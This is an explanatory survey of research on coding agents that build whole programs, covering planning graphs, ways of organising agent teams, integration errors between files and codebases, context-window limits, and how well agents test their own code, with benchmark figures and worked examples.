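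The ZeroRepo system first decides what the program should do. It starts with the user's description of the program, such as a machine-learning library, and a catalogue of 1.5 million software features. In each of 30 rounds, it selects features that closely match the description, along with some from parts of the catalogue it hasn't explored yet, and a language model discards those that don't fit. The model then sorts the remaining features into modules. For instance, a function that measures how well an algorithm has grouped data moves from the clustering module to the evaluation module.

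Next, ZeroRepo gives each module a folder and assigns related features to the same file. It records the data each module passes to others, such as a table of training data that goes from the loading module to the algorithms. The model uses this data flow to define shared data structures and then the interface of every function and class. Features that depend on one another, such as functions that load different file formats, go in the same class.

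The system writes the program only after this planning, following the links so that each function comes after those it needs. It writes each function's tests before its code, with up to eight rounds of debugging. Code enters the project only after it passes. ZeroRepo repeats the tests when it modifies a function, and also tests connected functions together. If a test fails, the system takes five votes from the model on whether the fault lies in the code or in the test and its environment.

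For the messaging service, the graph would need a link from account deletion to the search index. If the planner left it out, every function could pass its own tests while searches still returned a deleted user's messages. The method makes a plan easier to follow, but the language model still has to produce a correct one.

Luo and colleagues tested ZeroRepo on six well-known Python projects, including the web framework Django and the data library pandas. They renamed the projects to make memorised code less useful, and gave ZeroRepo only a general description of each. An automatic grader then counted how many of each original project's documented feature categories were present in the new code, and adapted 1,052 of the original tests to it.

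With o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, ZeroRepo covered 81.5% of the categories and passed 69.7% of the tests. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the other systems, covered 54.2% and passed 33.9%. The human-written originals passed only 81.0%, so even correct code can fail this grader. Human graders found a slightly smaller gap, with ZeroRepo at 62% and Claude Code at 33%.

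The gain looks even larger when the systems use the same model. With o3-mini, four other systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, passed 2.6% to 6.0% of the tests. Much of the difference comes from how much the systems built, since a test cannot pass if the feature it checks is missing. ZeroRepo wrote about 24,000 lines per project with o3-mini, while none of the other four averaged more than 550.

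It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the graph. The catalogue helped only a little. On the counterpart of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, ZeroRepo covered 87.2% of the categories without it and 95.7% with it, while Claude Code covered 59.6%. But ZeroRepo also tests each function before accepting it, so the comparison with other systems doesn't separate the effect of planning from that of testing. A narrower experiment removed only the graph from the search for relevant code. During integration testing, ZeroRepo needed an average of 6.2 steps to find the right place with the graph and 13.3 without it. For debugging, the figures were 5.8 and 8.5.

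These results are all from 2025. A year later, the best models completed most of the E2E-SWE projects without a separate planning system, and most of the models tested did their longest reasoning early in the run. Current models evidently do much of the planning themselves.

Giving agents a good plan can still help. In PolyCodeEval, both agents completed more projects when they received the folders, file names and interfaces in advance, but these came from working programs, so the plan was known to be sound. In E2EDevBench, designs from another agent made the results worse. That experiment used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a newer model might have noticed where the designs conflicted with the requirements.

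### Ten ways to organise a team

A plan that defines modules and interfaces lets several agents work at once. Each agent has less code to track, but also less information about what the others are doing. This risk had already appeared in MetaGPT, whose planning agents changed the names of functions that the tests had to call.

*An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of organising a team, usually of four agents. The teams built ten web applications based on university course projects, such as a messaging app, an online shop and a platform for live teaching. They received a requirements document but no detailed interfaces. About every four minutes, the harness sent each agent a summary of everyone's progress, and agents could also message each other directly.

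After each round, an automatic grader opened the application, checked it against the requirements and returned a list of faults. The team then had another round to fix them, for up to three rounds in total. This is much more help than an agent gets from hidden tests. In 94.7% of the runs, the final score was higher than the score after the first round.

Three models (DeepSeek v4 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM-5.2) built all ten applications in all ten modes. The table gives the average of their best scores out of 100.

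| Mode | How the team works | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| QA-first | One agent writes acceptance tests before the others start building | 83.3 |
| Rotation | The agents swap roles after each round | 83.3 |
| Feature squad | Each agent builds one part of the application, from the database to the screen | 82.5 |
| Pipeline | An architect, two developers and a tester work one after another | 81.9 |
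| Manager oversight | A manager who writes no code plans, assigns and reviews the work | 81.6 |
| Competitive | Two teams build the whole application and the better version wins | 81.5 |
| Swarming | The agents take tasks from a shared list | 79.3 |
| Adversarial | One agent looks for faults and can block completion | 77.1 |
| Layer specialists | Two agents build what users see and two build the server behind it | 76.9 |
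| Open-source review | A reviewer has to approve changes before they enter the project | 73.5 |

The top six modes scored within two points of each other, and Ren and colleagues ran most combinations only once, so the order of those modes means little. In their summary, they warn that heavy managerial oversight lowers quality, but the mode with a manager scored above the overall average of 80.1 and came first on two of the ten applications, including the messaging app. The warning applies better to open-source review, because the agents there spent much of their time reconciling changes they had already written.

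The best way to divide the work depends on the program. In a system for managing a company's equipment, a single operation may have to update the database, keep different companies' data apart and add an entry to a log. When the agents divided this work by layer, none of them was responsible for the whole operation, and the layer specialists averaged 57.2, compared with 82.4 for feature squads. On a platform for managing access rights, which splits cleanly into a settings page and a service that answers queries, the layer specialists had the best score of all, 96.3.

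Working in parallel did not save time overall. The four agents in a pipeline mostly wait for one another, yet pipelines took an average of 145 minutes to reach their best round, compared with 143 for the other nine modes. Repeated work, merging and repairs seem to have used up the time the teams saved by working in parallel.

### One agent's fault and another agent's work

Ren and colleagues sorted 1,440 failed checks by cause, leaving out those that failed because of the grader.

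| Cause | Share of failed checks | Share of runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete logic or unhandled special cases | 32.2% | 88% |
| Missing feature | 23.8% | 75% |
| Login, session or permission fault | 11.9% | 46% |
| Failure of a feature that the check depends on | 11.0% | 39% |
| Security and encrypted connections | 8.5% | 78% |
| Other fault in a feature | 6.1% | 38% |
| Missing documentation | 3.9% | 26% |
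| Faulty connection between the parts or with the user interface | 2.6% | 22% |

Most of the applications ran, and 86% of the failed items still earned partial credit. A typical fault was a missing step in a feature. In one example from the study, deleting an account ended the user's login but did not remove the messages.

The 11.0% in the fourth row are failures that spread from one feature to others. Suppose that two agents building a messaging service agree that the login function will return the user's number. The first agent writes the login code but returns the user's name instead. The second agent's inbox correctly follows the agreement, but it can't find any messages because it was given a name instead of a number. Ren and colleagues call such an agreement a contract, and a team that breaks one can lose credit for a lot of good work. In one run, the grader had to skip 14 later checks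 because a single feature was broken.

They describe this as a problem specific to teams, but an agent working alone can also break its own login. Such failures were common in E2EDevBench, where only one or two agents wrote each program. In a team, though, the agent whose feature stops working may not be the one that has to fix it. The figures also don't measure how much correct work was lost, because the skipped checks might have found further faults.

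### Teams with stronger models

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models in the study, built only the messaging app. On that app, GPT-5.5's best score ranged from 86 to 96 depending on the mode, Opus's from 72 to 97, and DeepSeek v4 Pro's from 43 to 90. The mode therefore mattered much less for GPT-5.5 than for DeepSeek, but Opus's score still varied by 25 points. The best mode differed from model to model, and these results cover only one application.

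The study has no single-agent runs, so we can't determine from it whether any of the teams did better than one agent would have with the same feedback. The highest score, 97, came from a feature squad running on Opus 4.8. In a progress report from that run, one agent wrote that the other three had crashed because of an error at the model's provider and that it had taken over the remaining user interface work. The run cost about $654. GPT-5.5 reached 96 with a different mode for $138, and DeepSeek v4 Pro reached 90 with a pipeline for $9.

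Teams of agents have had no clear advantage over single agents on issue-level tasks. Yang and colleagues used one agent per program in ProgramBench because well-tuned single agents had kept up with teams on SWE-bench. They also mention several reports of teams succeeding on much longer projects, including a C compiler that a group of Claude agents built in parallel. A team may be more useful when the code is too large for one agent's context window, but these reports describe individual projects and don't compare the team with a single agent on the same budget.

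Teams of agents do help strong models with some other tasks, such as web search. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's results for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team, and Opus 4.8 improved from 84.3% to 88.5%. Several agents can search in different places without affecting each other, and the team succeeds if one of them finds the answer. But when several agents write a program, all their parts have to work together.

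## Integration errors between files and components

An integration error is a fault in how the parts of a program fit together, although each part may work alone. A single agent faces this difficulty, as a team does, once it divides a program into files.

### Five kinds of integration error

The table gives an example of each kind from the messaging service, in Python.

| Kind of error | Code in one file | Code in another file | Result |
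|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched function signature | `delete_messages(user_id)` | `def delete_messages(user_id, reason):` | The program crashes when someone deletes an account |
| Incompatible data format | `sent = "14/05/2026"` | `if sent >= "2026-05-01":` | A search from 1 May misses a message from 14 May |
| Inconsistent shared state | `del accounts[user_id]` | `return user_id in open_logins` | A deleted user can go on sending messages |
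| Correct code that nothing calls | `def remove_from_index(user_id):` | `def delete_account(user_id):`, which never calls it | Searches still show a deleted user's messages |
| Missing dependency or build step | `import argon2` | A list of dependencies that contains only `flask` | The service doesn't start on a new computer |

The mismatched signature is the easiest to find, because Python stops with an error message as soon as the call runs. The date error produces no error message. Both dates are text, and Python compares text one character at a time, so this search finds only messages from the 21st or later, regardless of month or year.

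In the third example, the account code and the login code each keep their own record of who may use the service, and deleting an account updates only one. In the last example, the service needs the library argon2 to store passwords safely. The agent's computer has the library, so the service works there but fails on a computer without it. A missing build step has the same effect, for instance if the agent created the database tables by hand and never added that step to the start command.

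### Why tests of single functions miss them

Suppose the agent tests each function separately. Its test for `delete_messages` supplies both inputs, so it passes. Its test for account deletion replaces the message code with a simple stand-in that accepts one input, because the account code supplies only one, so this test passes too. In each test, the agent assumes the same number of inputs as in the code being tested, so neither test detects the mismatch.

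A test for `remove_from_index` calls the function directly, so it can pass even though no other code calls the function. To find such errors, a test has to run the parts together, for example by sending a message, deleting the sender's account and then searching for the message. The missing library can be found only by installing the project on a clean computer.

Other automatic checks find only some of these errors. A type checker compares function calls with definitions without running the program. It would catch the missing input, but it would accept the two dates because both are text.

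In *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) looked for faults that escape the usual checks. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write code for 60 changes to existing web projects, then searched the results for inconsistencies between files, such as a setting that the code reads but no file defines. They found 67 faults in 336 pieces of code. Type checkers caught two of them, and tests caught none.

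Both models date from 2024 and wrote the code from a prompt without running it. An agent that started the service would notice some of these faults at once, including most missing settings. The 67 faults are only those the new detectors found, so the study doesn't show how many other integration errors the tests would have caught.

### Possible and actual connections

Each of n parts can connect to n − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible connections is

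n(n − 1) / 2

Three parts have 3 possible connections between pairs, ten parts have 45, and the 50 files of the median original program in ProgramBench have 1,225. If an agent had a 99% chance of getting each connection right, independently of the others, it would get all 45 connections among ten parts right in 64% of its attempts.

In a good design, most pairs of parts never connect. If nine parts exchange data only through a tenth, which stores and retrieves everything, there are 9 connections instead of 45, and the agent would get them all right in 91% of attempts. But a fault in the storage part affects the other nine.

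Counting function calls can miss dependencies. In the date example, the message code and the search code don't have to call each other, but they depend on each other because they use the same stored messages.

The number of files changed is a poor guide to the risk on its own. In Mothukuri and Parizi's experiment, changes to a single file led to about 16 faults per 100 attempts, and ordinary changes to several files led to 13. Changes that spanned settings, data definitions and the code that handles every request led to 45.

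### Missing packages and setup steps

Models often misuse outside libraries when they write code without running it. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which looks at libraries that change quickly, reports that 84 of 100 generated files had at least one error in their imports, the lines that load code from elsewhere. Missing imports made up 34.6% of the 228 errors found. An agent can fix many of these quickly, since the program stops at a missing import and usually names it.

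Installing everything a program needs can be harder. *GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 54 everyday jobs, such as colouring an old photo or removing noise from a recording, each with an existing GitHub project that could do it. The agent had to work out how to use the project, install what the project needed and produce the result. Experts had first completed every task by following the projects' instructions.

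The models date from 2024 and 2025. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude 3.7, produced a usable output file for 72% of the tasks and a good enough result for 48%. Across the agents, 65% of the errors came from setting up the environment. Typical causes were missing system libraries and packages that needed conflicting versions of the same library. With GPT-4o, success rose when Ni and colleagues extended the time limit for each step from 2 minutes to 30, so some of these failures may have been slow installations that the harness cut off.

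Newer agents probably handle installation much better, but there is evidence that the problem persists in finished programs. Mothukuri and Parizi also examined 43 public projects built largely with AI tools and found faults in 35 of them. The most common fault, accounting for 474 of 1,152, was code that used a package that either did not exist or was missing from the project's list of dependencies. Some of these are probably false alarms, because the detector does not account for Python packages whose name in the code differs from their name in the public registry, such as `argon2`, which is registered as `argon2-cffi`.

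### Changes that span several codebases

Related programs often have separate codebases. If the messaging service also had a phone app, a new message format would require changes to both codebases. CrossSWE, released in November 2026, has 171 tasks of this kind from real projects. Most involve two codebases, and more than half require changes to over ten files.

One task concerns oauth2-proxy, which handles logins, and Higress, which forwards web traffic. When a login was renewed, several cookies (small pieces of data that identify the user's browser) ended up in a single line, and the login failed. Fixing this requires changing both programs, so that oauth2-proxy keeps the cookies as a list and Higress sends each one separately.

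Chen, Shi and colleagues, who built CrossSWE, confirmed this for every task by running the tests with each combination of old and new versions. With two codebases there are four combinations, and a task qualified only if the tests passed when both versions were new and failed with the other three combinations.

GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest pass@1 of the five models at 58.48%, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 52.63% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 50.29%. Inconsistency between codebases was the most common main cause of failure, accounting for 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures and between 29% and 41% for the three other models with published figures. Incomplete work caused about a quarter or more of those three models' failures.

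Chen, Shi and colleagues measured how much harder it is to change two codebases than one by splitting the two-codebase tasks into halves. The agent could still read both codebases but had to change only one. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose to 64.55% and DeepSeek's to 61.81%, so having to change both lowered scores by 6 to 9 percentage points. If success on the two halves were independent, the drop would have been larger, and GPT-6.1 Sol would have completed both halves in only about 42% of the tasks.

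More than a third of the half-size tasks still failed, so much of the difficulty remained even when the agent didn't have to coordinate two sets of changes. But some of those failures may also be integration errors, because the new code still had to work with the other codebase.

### Missing context in large systems

*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on much larger programs. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 29 systems, including the Python language, Django and Kubernetes, which manages programs across many computers. In each task, the agent has to carry out a planned change that the system's developers described in a proposal. One proposal is to replace the part of Python that reads a program's source code.

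The proposals average about 5,000 words, and the systems average 2.4 million lines of code. The developers' own changes average 5,500 lines in 65 files. The proposals describe the goal and the general design but rarely name the code to change.

The 28 agents were combinations of six models and five harnesses. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 14% of the tasks in two of the harnesses. The median agent completed 2%.

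Peng and colleagues then estimated why the agents failed. Fixed rules searched the record of each failed run for signs of 18 types of failure, such as making a final edit without running the tests again. A language model that did not know the outcome looked for six more types, which concern misunderstood requirements and poor plans. A run can show several signs, so each failed task counts as one unit, divided among them. If sign i has confidence cᵢ, its share is

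wᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ)

where k is the number of signs in that run. Confidence is 1 for a strong sign and 0.6 for a moderate one, and the calculation ignores weak ones. A run with one strong and one moderate sign would count as 0.625 of a failure for the first and 0.375 for the second.

Missing context from other modules caused the most failures, an average of 30 of the roughly 93 analysed per agent. Faults in editing the code came next, with about 25.

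The method may overstate this cause. The rule assigns this cause when an agent changes some but not all of the files in the developers' solution. The average solution has 65 files, so almost any unfinished attempt will miss a few. The tests also accept different designs, so a correct program might not need to change the same files. And the rule doesn't distinguish an agent that never found a file from one that stopped before editing it.

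A further experiment by Peng and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They gave three agents a list of the files in the developers' solution and a description of its interfaces. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 14% to 34%, GPT-5.6 Sol's from 3% to 25%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 1% to 17%. Knowing where the change belonged helped, but the interfaces also revealed part of the design. Even with this information, the best agent failed about two-thirds of the tasks.

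### Is the context window too small?

The limited size of a model's context window is a popular explanation for integration errors, but it doesn't account for all of the agents' failures. The systems in LoLBench are certainly too large for a model to hold in its window. At about 8.5 tokens per line of code, the average for projects in GitTaskBench, a system with 2.4 million lines has about 20 million tokens. At the same rate, the median original project in E2E-SWE would have about 63,000 tokens. That fits easily into a window of 200,000, yet the agents still failed many of those projects.

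The window also has to hold the record of the run, and *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that harder tasks can push this record past the limit. A larger window helps to some extent. *EdgeBench* (2026) compares versions of Claude Opus 4.8 with 200,000-token and million-token windows on 42 long tasks. The larger window raised the score by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve. Both versions could keep notes in files, which may be why the gain was modest.

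Shortening an agent's context can do harm. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which covers business decisions rather than programming, limiting the context made success fall faster as the number of steps grew. Padding the context also lowered success, but didn't make it fall faster with more steps. So context length doesn't seem to be the main reason longer tasks fail.

An agent also has to choose what to read. On LoLBench, the agents opened between 46% and 86% of the existing files that the developers had changed. *ContextBench* (2026) describes a smaller case involving Django, which supports several types of database. The agent had to fix a bug that made Django ignore a time-zone setting, and it searched for the name of a function that only the MySQL code uses. It saw the SQLite and Oracle folders in a file listing but never opened the relevant code in them, so a larger context window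 would not have helped. It reproduced the bug in SQLite but fixed only MySQL.

Even after reading the right code, an agent may not use it. For *ContextBench*, experts marked the code needed for each of 1,136 issue-level tasks. The harness recorded what each agent read, and the agent had to list the code it considered essential before submitting its fix. The share of useful code that the agent saw but then dropped is

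drop = 1 − (needed code on the final list) / (needed code the agent had read)

The figure was 18% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for the open-weight model Devstral 2. These models date from 2025, and the figures are only a rough measure because an agent may use code that it leaves off its list. However, all of this code had been in the context window at some point.

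Long contexts can make the problem worse. *CORVUS* (2026) summarises several studies in which models used information less reliably as the input grew, even when it fitted in the context window. In Mothukuri and Parizi's experiment, models made 8 faults per 100 attempts with only a task description, 33 when they also received ten similar files, and 25 when they received the files relevant to the change. The mix of tasks and models differed between these conditions, so the exact size of the increase is not reliable.

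A small context window can therefore explain some failures in very large systems and very long runs. But agents also make integration errors in projects that would fit into the window several times over, where the more likely causes are that the agent doesn't look at the right code or doesn't take it into account.

### From existing systems to new ones

CrossSWE and LoLBench test changes to existing software, where an agent has to discover connections that other people made. In a new project, the agent decides both sides of every connection itself. The code is also much shorter, as the average system in LoLBench has over 300 times as many lines as the median original in E2E-SWE. Finding the right files should therefore be a much smaller problem in a new project, and the failure shares from CrossSWE and LoLBench don't apply to it directly.

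However, agents can find existing software easier to work on when they are already familiar with it. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes an experiment that disguised the codebases in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs do. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and more than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into exploring the code and finding the right place in it. Agents are evidently familiar with popular projects, so they may miss more connections in a company's private code than the benchmarks suggest.

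The same kinds of error also occur in new projects. *RealBench* (2026), which has models write whole codebases from a design, reports that missing modules and placeholder code cause failures in the parts that should connect to them. Such faults directly caused a smaller share of failures in E2EDevBench and the study of agent teams by Ren and colleagues than in CrossSWE, but each study defines its categories differently.

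Building new software also becomes more like changing existing software as the project grows. By the last feature request for a product in ViBench 2.0, the agent is changing an existing system. If the harness has compacted the conversation, the agent may have to search its own code for connections that are no longer in its context.

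## How agents check their own work

Agents usually check their work in a loop. The agent writes a test, runs it and reads the output. For example, it might delete a test account and then search for that account's messages. If they are still there, it can repair the messaging service before anyone else notices the fault. When a test fails, the agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong, change one of them and run the test again. It stops when it judges that the work is finished.

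Models differ widely in how often they write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,000 runs of six models on SWE-bench Verified. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote new test files for 97.6% of the tasks and solved 63.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and solved 71.8%.

Much of the code in the test files that agents write only prints values, and the agent has to judge whether they are right. An assertion, such as `assert total == 3`, contains the expected value and fails if the result is different. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for a task, they contained an average of about 5 assertions and 20 print statements.

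Chen and colleagues then ran four of the models again with new instructions. When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 did so for nearly every task but solved 359 of the 500, as many as before. When told not to write any, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and used about half as many input tokens. None of the differences in tasks solved was statistically significant. But these are issue-level tasks, where an agent can also run the project's existing tests. An agent that starts from an empty workspace often has only the tests it writes itself.

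### When the code and its tests share a mistake

An agent's own tests can make its code seem more correct than it is. In E2EDevBench, the agents' code did much better on the agents' own tests than on tests adapted from the original projects. One reason is that an agent working alone usually has no oracle, the testers' term for a source of correct values. It therefore derives the expected value for each assertion from the same specification it used to write the code.

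Suppose the specification lets users search for messages "from 1 May to 14 May", and the agent wrongly takes this to exclude the 14th. Its code leaves out messages sent that day. Its test sends one message on the 13th and one on the 14th, and expects the search to find only the first. The test passes because it makes the same mistake as the code, so the agent has no reason to reread the specification.

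The problem gets worse if the model has already seen the faulty code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models, most of them small, write solutions to function-level tasks, and kept one faulty solution per task, preferring faults that few of the reference tests revealed. The models then wrote tests, which counted as detecting a fault if they failed on the faulty code and passed on the correct solution.

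When a model wrote tests in a conversation that already contained the faulty code as its own answer, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a new conversation with only the task description detected 25%. Asking a model that could see the code to reason step by step, or to review its own tests, did not close the gap.

The tests written from the description alone caught more faults than those written with the faulty code in view, and this must be because their expected values were right more often. They were not more numerous, did not run more of the code, and often included fewer inputs for which the faulty and correct programs give different results. They still missed three-quarters of the faults. Writing tests in a new conversation hides the faulty code from the model, but the model can misread the description the same way it did when it wrote the code.

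A more explicit specification reduces this risk. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) reports an experiment in which one model wrote small Python functions from a short request and another wrote the tests. In one version, the tester saw only the request and a reminder to cover unusual inputs. In the other, it also received the specification as a list of rules. With the same number of tests, the code was correct after repairs 38 percentage points more often when the tester had the rules. Doubling the number of tests without the rules barely helped.

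Without the rules, the tests also rejected a third of the functions that were already correct, which can lead an agent to break working code. In one example, a function had to write a duration as "1h", but a wrong expected value in the test pushed the repair towards "1h 0m 0s".

Part of the 38-point gain comes from new information. The model wrote the code without access to the rules, so the failing tests revealed requirements that the short request left out. An agent given the full specification from the start would probably gain less.

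### Planted faults in 165 programs

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., October 2026) measures how well agents can test a whole program when given a detailed specification. It uses 165 of the command-line programs from ProgramBench. For each program, a coding agent wrote a specification from the existing reference tests, then corrected it over several rounds until it caused few failures. The specifications have a median length of about 5,600 words. The agent being evaluated receives only the specification and has to write a complete set of tests.

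To measure how good those tests are, the researchers had coding agents plant faults in copies of the original program. Each faulty copy, called a mutant, violates one requirement, and there are 74 per program on average. The mutation score is

mutation score = mutants that fail at least one valid test / all mutants

A test is valid if the correct program passes it. Invalid tests don't count, because a test that always fails would appear to catch every fault.

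Suppose an agent writes ten tests for the messaging service. A correct version passes nine of them and fails the tenth, which expects the wrong error message. The validity rate is 90%, and only the nine valid tests count towards the mutation score. There are four mutants.

| Planted fault | Test that would catch it | Do the nine tests include it? |
|---|---|---|
| The search leaves out the last day of a date range | Search for a message sent on the last day | Yes |
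| Deleting an account leaves its messages in other inboxes | Delete an account and open a recipient's inbox | Yes |
| A message to two people reaches only the first | Send a message to two people | No |
| The search ignores the dates if the user also enters a word | Search by word and date together | No |

The tests catch two of the four mutants, so the mutation score is 50%.

Egashira and colleagues also had each agent write the program itself from the same specification, and ran the reference tests on it.

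| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the agent's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The agents' programs passed an average of 82% of the reference tests, but each agent's own tests caught fewer than 60% of the planted faults. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because most of the planted faults make a program fail exactly one reference test. Such narrow faults are easy to miss, and agents' real mistakes may be easier to find.

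The agents' programs had faults to find. The median program has 679 reference tests, and more than 50 of them would fail at a pass rate of 92%.

The tests here missed faults mainly because they lacked the inputs that would reveal them, not because their expected values were wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the original program to see the correct output, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score only rose from 37.7% to 38.1%. Wrong expected values would probably matter more with a less detailed specification.

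One of the programs, ast-grep, searches code for patterns. According to the specification, its `run` command accepts several files at once, and one mutant ignores all but the first. Opus tested the command with two files and caught the fault, while Sol tested it with only one, which could not reveal the fault. Another mutant produces a script for the wrong command shell. Opus requested that script but checked only that it was long and mentioned the program's commands, so the faulty version passed.

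Writing more tests helps to some extent. Opus wrote about 9% fewer tests than the reference suites contain, and Sol about 80% fewer. Sol's mutation score rose from 31.3% at low reasoning effort to 46.5% at "xhigh". Combining the suites from Opus, Sol and Gemini added little, catching 59% of all mutants compared with 54% for Opus alone.

### Testing something other than what the user does

A correct test of the right requirement can still miss a fault if it runs the wrong part of the program. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in many of the failures on FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks in 34 existing codebases. Each task develops one feature over two to eight stages, and everything that worked at an earlier stage has to keep working.

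One task extends the drawing program Excalidraw. The user first asks for a menu for creating a new shape from an existing one, then for an arrow that joins the two, and then for the arrow to follow when someone drags either shape. Later requests add ways to convert, blur and clip shapes. At the end, hidden tests check all the requested features together, along with the program's original behaviour.

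The researchers ran 12 models in Claude Code under three conditions. When the agents received all the requirements at once, they completed 40.3% of the tasks. When the requirements arrived in stages, they completed 51.6%, perhaps because they could concentrate on one request at a time and had more turns to work. In the third condition, a simulated user also reported failures, and the agents completed 64.1%.

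Feng and colleagues then examined all 263 failures from the third condition. In 198 of them (75.3%), the agent either did not check the feature the way a user would reach it or tested a stand-in. In one type of case, the agent tested an internal function that merges data and the test passed, but the part of the program that answers users' requests still ran the old code. The messaging service's function for clearing the search index could likewise pass its own test, even though nothing called it.

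Better checks might have prevented fewer than three-quarters of the failures. The review covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents skip the same checks and still succeed. In 140 of the 263 failures, the agent also kept working without fixing a problem it knew about, and another test might not have helped it fix that.

Testing components separately is especially risky when they keep separate records of the same thing, like the account code and login code whose records of a deleted user conflicted. Inconsistent shared state was the main cause of 35 of the 108 failures (32.4%) on tasks that no model solved, but only 4 of the 155 failures (2.6%) on tasks that some models solved.

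The contrast suggests that shared state is one reason some tasks are hard for every model, but the evidence includes only nine unsolved tasks. All 12 models failed each of them, so as few as three tasks could account for the 35 failures. The causes are also less certain for these tasks, because there were no successful runs to compare with the failed ones.

### Testing against the original program

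An agent doesn't have to guess the expected values if it can run a program that already behaves correctly. *RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) presents a benchmark built around this idea. The agent has to reproduce a library in another programming language, with 400 tasks from Python to JavaScript and 200 from C or C++ to Rust. It may not use outside packages or call the original code from its new program.

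Each task is based on a file that calls 1 to 20 of the library's functions. The agent gets a description of these functions and four examples with their correct outputs. To create the hidden tests, a language model suggested inputs, and the researchers ran the original library on each one 20 times. They discarded inputs that caused an error or gave varying results. The agent's program passes only if its output exactly matches the original library's on every remaining input, about 40 per task.

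Zhang and colleagues report that the strongest agents scored between 30% and 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 54.7% on the JavaScript tasks and 47.6% on the Rust tasks. Some programs written with the OpenHands harness failed even the four examples in the prompt, which the agent could have checked itself.

To improve these results, Zhang and colleagues propose a method called Agentic Code-Test Evolution. A coding agent first writes the whole program. A testing agent then makes up new inputs and runs the original library on them to get the correct outputs, again discarding inputs that cause errors or give varying outputs. The new program runs on the same inputs. If its output differs from the library's, the coding agent receives the error messages and revises its code. The loop ends when all the tests pass or the coding agent reaches its revision limit.

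The expected values come from the original library, so they aren't affected if the coding agent misreads the description. The table shows the share of JavaScript tasks solved with DeepSeek V3.1, a 2025 model.

| Harness | No revision | Up to one revision | Up to two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 26.1% | 36.2% | 42.9% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 43.8% | 45.7% | 52.1% |

The method clearly helped, particularly with OpenHands, whose score on the hardest tasks rose from 18.1% to 37.1%. It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the correct outputs, because the agents also got extra attempts. A fairer comparison would give another agent the same number of revisions but make it work out the expected outputs itself.

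The gain is compatible with the result from TestSuiteBench, where access to the original program hardly improved the tests, because the two experiments measure different things. The mutation score in TestSuiteBench depends on how many of the planted faults the tests catch. In RepoZero, the agent repairs its own faults, and even an incomplete set of tests can reveal some of them. About half of the tasks still failed after two revisions, either because the tests missed a fault or because the agent couldn't repair it.

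### Supplied tests and new software

Tests written by people can serve the same purpose as a reference program. *TDFlow*, a system by Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), repeatedly writes and debugs a fix until the fix passes a given set of tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 94.3% of the tasks with the benchmark's tests and 68.0% when it had to write the tests itself. It solved 93.3% of the tasks for which all the tests it wrote were valid.

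Han and colleagues may overstate their case when they conclude that writing good tests is now the main obstacle. The supplied tests also decided the score, so the 94.3% doesn't show that the fixes would pass any further checks. The tasks where all the system's own tests were valid may also have been easier. Supplied tests were not enough for the whole projects in NL2Repo-Bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on most of the libraries even when it could see the tests.

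When an agent has to write its own tests, their quality depends a lot on how much it knows about the intended behaviour. *REAgent* (2026) reports that a simple method of generating tests for software issues produced correct ones in only 13% of cases. A method that first worked out the requirements raised this to between 23% and 46%. In TestSuiteBench, which provides long specifications, 88% of the tests were valid. Tests for issues have to meet a stricter standard, since they must also reproduce the original bug, but issue reports also contain much less detail.

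A reference program is available when a company replaces an old system or translates a library into another language. The agent can run the old program to find out what it does, although the new program may then reproduce the old one's bugs. A new messaging service has no reference program, but the agent can still test general rules that don't need an exact expected value, for example that a search never returns a message from outside the chosen dates. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, such tests caught 28 of 30 bugs, but the model also invented rules that were not in the specification.

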